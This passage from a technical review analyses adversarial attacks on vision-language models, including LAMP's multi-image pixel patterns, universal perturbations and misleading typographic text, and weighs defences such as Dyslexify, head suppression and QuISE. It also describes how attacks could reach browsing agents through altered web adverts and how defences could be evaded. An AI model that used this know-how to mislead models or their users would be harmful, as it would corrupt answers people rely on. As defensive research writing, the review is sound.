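| Q-Bench | 2 | 34.0% | 59.8% | 46.6% | 71.4% |
| BLINK | 1.9 on average | 52.9% | 61.9% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Mantis-Eval | 2.5 on average | 44.2% | 77.0% | 57.6% | 73.4% |
| MVBench | 8 | 51.7% | 72.7% | 61.6% | 77.7% |

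In NLVR2, a model must decide whether a statement about two photographs is true or false, as *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* (2019) explains. LAMP's success rate of 52.7% is therefore about what random answers would give, even if the researchers counted only questions that the model had previously answered correctly, since guessing would get about half of those wrong. Reducing a model from 85% accuracy to guessing is serious damage, but it doesn't show that the patterns can steer the model to a particular answer.

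LAMP's success rate on NLVR2 was about 67% against LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL-Chat. Guessing can't explain this, because even a model that was always pushed towards "true" would be wrong only about half the time. One possible reason is that some replies were not valid answers. A model can also do worse than guessing without any attack. OpenFlamingo, an older model, for example, scored only 36.4% on NLVR2 in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

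### Does the effect spread to clean images?

NLVR2 and Q-Bench have two images per question, so altering two leaves no clean image for the effect to spread to. Ishmam and colleagues define their attack as leaving at least one image clean, but don't explain how they handled these questions. Only MVBench, which uses eight frames from a video, still has mostly clean images when two are altered. LAMP's 77.7% there, against 61.6% for the best earlier attack, is the paper's best evidence that a few altered images can spoil an answer that depends on many.

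The researchers also varied the number of altered images. Success rose clearly from one to two, then hardly changed up to five, which they attribute to contagion. But they name Mantis-Eval as the benchmark for this test, and its questions average 2.5 images. If every question has at least two images, at least half have exactly two and so have no third image to alter, and success would level off even without contagion.

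The position of the altered images had a modest effect. The attack worked best when the first two images were altered, slightly less well with the last two, and least well with only the first or only the last. Tokens attend only to earlier ones, so altered images at the end can't influence the clean images before them, but they can still influence any text that follows and the answer. Because the attack was only slightly weaker with the last two images, much of its effect probably doesn't pass through the clean images. Huynh and colleagues found something similar with ordinary irrelevant images, whose influence passed largely through the question.

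The contagion objective may raise success for reasons other than spreading the attack to clean images. Adding it to the first three objectives raised success on Mantis-CLIP by 4.9 points on MVBench, and by more on NLVR2 (6.1) and Q-Bench (6.5), where there may have been no clean images. The objective also draws the text's attention to the altered images, which could explain the gain. LAMP also worked on two benchmarks with a single image per question, with success rates of 73.45% and 68.31% on Mantis-CLIP.

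### Two figures for the same test

The paper reports two different success rates for LAMP without the contagion objective against Mantis-CLIP on Mantis-Eval: 70.32% and, in the appendix, 61.1%. The complete attack reached 73.4%, so contagion added about either 3 or 12 percentage points.

The smaller gain fits the other results better. Adding contagion to the first three objectives raised success on Mantis-Eval from 68.66% to 71.88%, again about 3 points. The version that scored 61.1% should include those three objectives and index suppression, yet it did worse than the first two objectives alone, which reached 63.68%. The 70.32% may also be wrong, because another table gives the same number for the complete attack. Mantis-Eval has only 217 questions, so a 3-point gain is about seven questions and, on this benchmark alone, could be chance. The gains on the larger benchmarks make it more likely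 that contagion helps.

The 61.1% appears alongside a measure called the contamination index, which is meant to show how strongly altered images influence the rest of the input:

contamination index = sum of [attention(i → j) × (1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ))] / (|C| × |N|)

The sum runs over every pair of a clean token i and an altered token j. Attention(i → j) is the share of i's attention that goes to j, and cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) is the cosine similarity of their internal representations. |C| and |N| are the numbers of clean and altered tokens. The index is high when clean tokens attend strongly to altered tokens whose representations differ from their own. Adding the contagion objective raised the index from 0.14 to 0.31.

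These values can't come from the formula as printed. Each image takes up 576 tokens in Mantis-CLIP, so two altered images take up 1,152. One token's attention to all of them adds up to at most 1, and the second factor is at most 2, which limits the index to 2/1,152, or about 0.002. The researchers must have scaled the index differently, perhaps by not dividing by |N|.

The index is also an odd measure of contamination. If the altered images made the clean tokens identical to the altered ones, the second factor would be 0 and so would the index. The contagion objective directly rewards attention to altered tokens, so a rise in the index shows that the training worked, but not that this attention caused the wrong answers. A better test would block attention from the clean images to the altered ones and count how many answers become correct again.

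### Finding a pattern that recurs

Averaging many pictures that carry the same universal perturbation can reveal the perturbation, just as it can reveal yellow attack text that is always in the same places. A pattern made for one picture doesn't have this weakness.

Suppose again that a colour value at one pixel has a standard deviation of 60 between photographs, and that the pattern raises it by 12. In an average of n pictures, chance variation shrinks to 60/√n:

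| Pictures averaged | Chance variation | Change from the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 12 |
| 100 | 6 | 12 |
| 2,500 | 1.2 | 12 |

Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, used this method to remove invisible watermarks, which are also faint patterns added to pictures. They averaged watermarked images, subtracted an average of clean ones, and took the result to be the watermark. The clean images didn't have to be the originals of the watermarked ones. The detector for one watermarking method, Tree-Ring, recognised every watermarked image beforehand but only 14% after they subtracted a pattern estimated from 5,000 images.

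A defender could look for LAMP's patterns in the same way, but nobody in these studies tried it. Yang and colleagues also knew which images had watermarks. If only one in 100 incoming pictures carried the pattern, the average change would fall from 12 to 0.12, and the defender would need 250,000 pictures to reduce chance variation to the same size. Averaging all the advertisements from one account would be more promising. The defender would also have to resize the pictures so that the patterns line up.

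An attacker can respond by using several patterns, much as a non-repeating attack uses several words. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made five patterns for the same classifier, with pairwise cosine similarities of at most 0.1. When Yang and colleagues mixed three Tree-Ring watermarks in one collection, removal worked much less well, and the detector's score rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But new patterns take more effort than new words if each training run needs 48 hours of GPU time.

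### Defences built for a different attack

Ishmam and colleagues tested LAMP against two defences on Mantis-CLIP and Mantis-Eval. Its success rate was 69.21% with Blacklight and 70.23% with added random noise, compared with 73.43% without a defence. They conclude that the attack is robust, but both defences are designed to stop attackers who repeatedly query the target model.

LAMP's patterns are ready before the first image reaches the target, so Blacklight has no series of nearly identical images to detect. Li and colleagues, who built Blacklight, treat attacks prepared on another model as a separate problem and recommend combining Blacklight with other defences. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding random noise to make the target's answers less useful to an attacker who is learning from them, but LAMP doesn't learn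 from the target's answers.

The comparison with other attacks is unreliable too. The main text lists success rates of 56.33% with noise and 20.21% with Blacklight for one earlier attack, but the appendix lists the same two figures for a different attack.

Researchers have developed defences against universal perturbations, mostly for older image classifiers. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained one network to clean images and a separate detector to decide when to use the cleaned version. They report success rates of up to 97.5% on patterns the system had not seen. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) reports that a defence trained on one kind of universal attack also worked against several others, which matters because an attacker can change patterns.

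Retraining the model on known patterns has helped less. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a classifier with ten patterns, a newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes a more promising method that updates the model and the pattern together during training, so the model doesn't just learn to resist a fixed set.

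A newer detector, described in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), works without prior knowledge of the pattern. It compares an image with many general text prompts and checks whether the similarities look normal and stay stable when the image changes slightly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested it on CLIP-type models with several kinds of pixel attack. It might flag an altered advertisement before an answering model receives it, but the study did not test it against LAMP.

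### From benchmarks to a web page

All the models that Ishmam and colleagues attacked are open, and most date from 2023 or 2024. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) shows that universal perturbations can also affect commercial models. On images not used to create the perturbation, its attack improved on the strongest earlier universal method by 23.7% on GPT-4o and 19.9% on Gemini 2.0. But the attack is designed to make the model mistake the altered image for something else, so the paper doesn't show whether altering one image can spoil answers about others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 are also several generations old.

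Ishmam and colleagues added the patterns directly to benchmark images. A website may compress, crop or resize an advertisement, and each of these steps could damage a faint pattern. A model that browses the web may also receive a screenshot of the whole page, with the advertisement taking up only a small part of it. MVBench was the only benchmark where most images were clean, and two of its eight images (25%) were altered. One advertisement among 30 pictures would be about 3%, and success rates at that proportion are unknown.

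## Defences that discount or remove misleading text

Some defences weaken the effect of text in each image separately, so unlike filters that look for repeated words, they don't depend on the attacker repeating anything. Some change the model, and others change the image before the model processes it. They don't help against faint pixel patterns or harm spread over several images.

### One learned token

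Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both of CLIP's networks unchanged and added one token to the label texts. CLIP then compares an image with "a photo of a DP dog", where DP is a learned vector instead of a word. Training adjusts this vector so that CLIP labels attacked images correctly while its probabilities for ordinary images stay about the same.

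Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 64.5% on photographs with real misleading notes, and from 34.6% to 44.2% on images with typed words. It fell by only 0.6 points on ten ordinary image collections. The method needs a list of labels to put the token in front of, so it doesn't suit models that answer open questions.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

A CLIP vision transformer has a token for each image patch and a class token that collects information from the patches. The class token's final state becomes the image's embedding. In each layer, several attention heads move information between tokens in parallel, each with its own attention weights.

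In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to identify either the object or the written word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time. This suggested that a few late attention heads add most of the text information to the class token.

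To find those heads, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and averaged this ratio for each head:

text attention = class token's attention to patches with text / class token's attention to all patches

They then went down the ranking, starting with the highest ratio:

1. Switch off the next head, so that it adds nothing to the class token, and measure accuracy on attacked and ordinary images.
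2. If accuracy on attacked images doesn't improve, switch the head back on and try the next one.
3. If it does improve, leave the head off, but stop the search if accuracy on ordinary images would be at least 1 percentage point below the original model's.

The search also ends after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest.

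Dyslexify raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 images with misleading notes. Accuracy on images without misleading text mostly stayed within 1 point of the original, although one model lost 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food. In a test on a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions, misleading words lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%. The method suits this task because a doctor rarely needs the model to read words on a photograph of skin.

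A simpler defence did better on typed words, however. The researchers ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, with typed attack texts:

| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
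| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images by at most 0.3 points. Its main drawback is that the detector has to process every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no work afterwards. Typed words in standard fonts are easy to detect, so blurring's advantage might shrink with handwriting.

### Finding the heads without labels

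Dyslexify's search requires labelled images, because it measures accuracy after each step. An attention head can also attend to text without passing on any information about it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) proposed choosing heads by the information they pass on.

They trained a small network for each head in the last fifth of the layers. It breaks the head's output into many features, few of which are active at once. For each feature, they collected the images that activate it most and calculated a clarity score:

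clarity = average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of these images

A feature that responds to Siamese cats has high clarity because the images that activate it look alike, while a feature that responds to lettering has low clarity because its images may be product labels, posters and watermarks with little else in common. The method selects heads whose average clarity is more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. In those heads, it zeroes the class token's attention to all patches.

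Another version, text attribution, adds words to the edges of images and calculates how much the patches with text contribute to each feature. It needs a small labelled sample to set its threshold. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five CLIP models. Disentangling and PAINT are small collections of photographs with sticky notes, and the last column uses 5,000 images to which an image-editing model added signs, posters and other text.

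| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, original figures | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

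The new method is better than Dyslexify, but probably by less than the table suggests. On RTA-100, its two versions lead the original Dyslexify figures by only 1.4 and 2.3 points, and on PAINT they are slightly behind. The largest gap, on Disentangling, is unreliable because the new and older methods probably weren't tested on the same photographs. The percentages for individual models fit a test set of 160 images for the new method and 180 for the older ones.

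A simpler method from the same group did about as well. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues tested random directions in each head's output instead of training a network to find features. This took less than a minute per model and gave average accuracies of 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on the edited images. The November method's main advantage is therefore that its clarity version needs neither labels nor images with added text.

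The November paper's abstract gives the loss on ordinary images as up to 1%, but the clarity version lost 3.3 points on the largest model. To reduce this, Liu and colleagues added a gate that switches off a selected head only when

(head's output strength on this image − its average on text-free images) / standard deviation > θ

where θ is a threshold that they tuned for each model. The gate cut the loss on the largest model to 0.4 points. Average accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 69.9% to 67.7%, so some of the protection went too.

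Switching off heads helps much less in models that answer questions. An easy group of misleading words cut Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 94.6% to 49.9%, and the defence raised it only to 52.3%. The defence improved Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.8% and hardly changed InternVL3.5-8B's. These models pass all the patch tokens to the language model, so the patches that show the writing can probably still convey it. Hufe and colleagues had warned of this limitation.

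### Replacing the text and asking again

*QuISE* describes a defence for answering models that changes only the image, so it also works with models that users can reach only over the internet. It has six steps:

1. The model answers the question about the original image.
2. The model lists the text in the image, and a text-recognition program finds where each piece is.
3. The model selects the pieces that could affect its answer. If there are none, the first answer stands.
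4. An editing program removes the selected text. The model checks candidate words from a fixed list, and the system picks two that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
5. Another program writes each replacement where the original text was. This produces two edited images, and the model answers the question about each.
6. If the two answers agree, the system uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the first one.

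Suppose a note beside a clock reads "taxi" and the model calls the object a taxi. The defence might change the note to "theory" in one copy of the image and "custom" in another. If the model answers "clock" for both copies, the defence replaces "taxi" with "clock". But if the question is what the note says, the model will answer "theory" and "custom". Because these answers differ, the defence keeps the original answer, "taxi", which is correct.

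The researchers tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images and reported two rates:

recovery rate = answers that the attack made wrong and the defence corrected / all answers that the attack made wrong

harm rate = answers that were right under attack but wrong after the defence / all answers that were right under attack

The recovery rate includes only questions that the model answered correctly without the attack. All figures in the table are percentages:

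| Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

A prompt that told the models to inspect suspicious text before answering recovered only 18.8% to 29.2% and did harm in 2.3% to 13.0% of cases. Editing the image is clearly more effective. Over half of the test images came from the 2024 benchmark by Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, which uses easily confused categories and caused the most errors. QuISE had much less room for improvement on SCAM's handwritten notes, where it raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 99.1% to 99.7%.

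Even a high recovery rate can leave errors in a set of images. If an attack misleads the model on six of ten images and QuISE corrects each error independently with a probability of 75%, it has only about an 18% chance (0.75⁶) of correcting all six. A single remaining error may cause trouble, as it did for the household robot.

### The cost for ten images

The paper doesn't give the total number of model calls, but the steps allow an estimate. After the first answer, QuISE needs one call to list the text, one to select the relevant pieces, and two to answer the question about the edited images. It also has to check replacement words for each selected piece. If one call is enough for each check, an image with K relevant pieces of text needs 4 + K extra calls:

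| What each image contains | Extra calls per image | Extra calls for ten images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No text | 1 | 10 |
| Only irrelevant text | 2 | 20 |
| One relevant piece | 5 | 50 |
| Three relevant pieces | 7 | 70 |

Ten images with one misleading word each would therefore need 60 calls instead of 10. The number rises if the model checks every candidate word separately, or rejects the first list and has to check another. QuISE also runs programs on each image to recognise, remove and rewrite text.

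This estimate assumes a separate question about each image, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If one question covered all ten images, the system could send two edited sets of ten, reducing the extra calls from 50 to 32. The researchers didn't test this.

### When the task needs the text

The main objection to these defences is that many tasks require reading. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Read or Ignore?*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to decide whether it can proceed and identify the speed limit. A misleading word might make the car stop needlessly, but a model that ignores all text can't read the speed limit. They asked both kinds of question about the same scenes and found that neither strong models nor existing defences handled both well.

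Dyslexify isn't designed to preserve reading. On a word-recognition test with a short list of possible answers, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from 74.8% to 54.5%. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading. The November method probably impairs reading too, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure this. Their gate is unlikely to help, because it responds to strong output from heads that process text, which a real road sign can cause as easily as a misleading note.

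Defense-Prefix adds a token only to the label texts, so the operator can leave it out when a task requires reading text in the image. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the image encoder a written instruction to use or ignore text. Both approaches depend on someone knowing in advance whether the task requires reading.

QuISE decides separately for each question. On 1,000 questions about signs and other text in unattacked photographs, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80.5% of its original performance with QuISE, compared with 40.5% when it used only one edited image and no comparison of answers. The second edit therefore justifies the extra call, but an application that mainly reads text would still lose about a fifth of its performance. The harm rate of about 1% doesn't include this loss because it covers only attacked images.

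Deleting the selected text gave 0.9 to 2.5 points higher accuracy under attack than QuISE, but kept 37 to 42 points less of the reading performance. Deletion is the better choice for tasks that never require reading.

QuISE offers little protection when the attack targets the text the model must read to answer. For example, an attacker might put a false speed limit next to the real one. If QuISE replaces both numbers, the model can no longer find the answer. If the two edited images then lead to different answers, QuISE keeps the first answer, which may be the false limit. Screens and documents are also difficult because they can contain dozens of relevant pieces of text, and each one requires more processing.

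Waseda and colleagues propose training a model on both kinds of question, so that it learns when to read text and when to ignore it. They report that this protects against misleading words without suppressing the model's reading. This is probably the best answer to the objection for anyone who can retrain the model, but users of closed commercial models can't do so.

### Are closely matched words harder to discount?

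Wang and colleagues' strongest attacks used words already close to the image in CLIP's embedding space. A defence that only weakens the effect of writing should do worse against such words. In the earlier apple example, "pear" needed a push of 0.15 to overtake the correct label, and "iPod" needed 0.23. Both attacks succeed if a written word gives a push of 0.32, but if a defence halves that to 0.16, only "pear" still succeeds.

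The heads that these defences switch off respond mainly to the shape of writing. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letters, their text-attribution measure ranked the heads in nearly the same order as it had for real words in a smaller CLIP model (correlation 0.98) and in a similar order in a larger one (0.79). An attacker therefore gains little from changing the words alone. But if the defence weakens all words about equally, the most likely to succeed will be those that need the least influence to change the model's answer.

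Results on answering models give some support to this. *Read or Ignore?* sorts its attack words by how closely they are related to the true object: "fire hydrant" is close to "traffic sign", for example, and "boy" is distant. The table is based on Liu and colleagues' counts of correct answers to 3,166 questions for each group of words:

| Model | Attack words | Errors without defence | Net errors removed | Share removed |
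| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Distant | 817 | 67 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Medium | 911 | 64 | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Close | 1,111 | 54 | 4.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | Distant | 1,561 | 31 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | Medium | 1,627 | 33 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | Close | 1,689 | 8 | 0.5% |

Close words caused more errors, and the defence removed a smaller share of those errors. This is weak evidence, because repeated runs of the same test differed by up to 0.8 points, or about 25 answers. The benchmark also uses a hierarchy of categories to measure closeness, so it wouldn't count "sidewinder" as close to a pizza, though CLIP does.

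Similarity should matter much less to a defence that removes the word completely, since a word that is no longer in the image cannot affect the answer. QuISE may even find closely related words more easily, because it looks for text that could affect the answer, and "lycaenid" is an obvious candidate when the question is which insect the picture shows.

### What a test on non-repeating sets would add

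None of these studies tested its defence on a non-repeating set. *QuISE* and the July paper by Liu and colleagues both cite Wang and colleagues' attack, but neither includes it in its experiments.

Using a different word on each image wouldn't by itself weaken these defences. Their benchmarks already contain many different words, and the researchers score each image separately, so a set with randomly assigned, non-repeating words should give similar results. It is unclear how well the defences work when an attacker matches the words to the images by similarity.

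Researchers could run such a test on Wang and colleagues' 579-image sets by applying Dyslexify or blurring to the images with random words and to those with matched words, then checking whether the matched words keep their advantage. QuISE in its present form can't protect a CLIP classifier, because it needs a model that can list text and answer questions. Each photograph in the CLIP experiment has its word in eight places, so blurring or replacing every copy would alter more of the picture. If QuISE treated the copies as separate pieces of text, ten images would need 120 extra calls.

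A thorough test would also include attackers who know about the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible for Dyslexify, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words against it. But an attacker with a copy of the defended model could try many words and keep the ones that still work, much as Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues searched for misleading words and logos. Some of the logos they found contain no text, so a defence that relies on detecting text would have nothing to blur or replace. Liu and colleagues say that handwriting, extreme warping and very low contrast might get past their defence.
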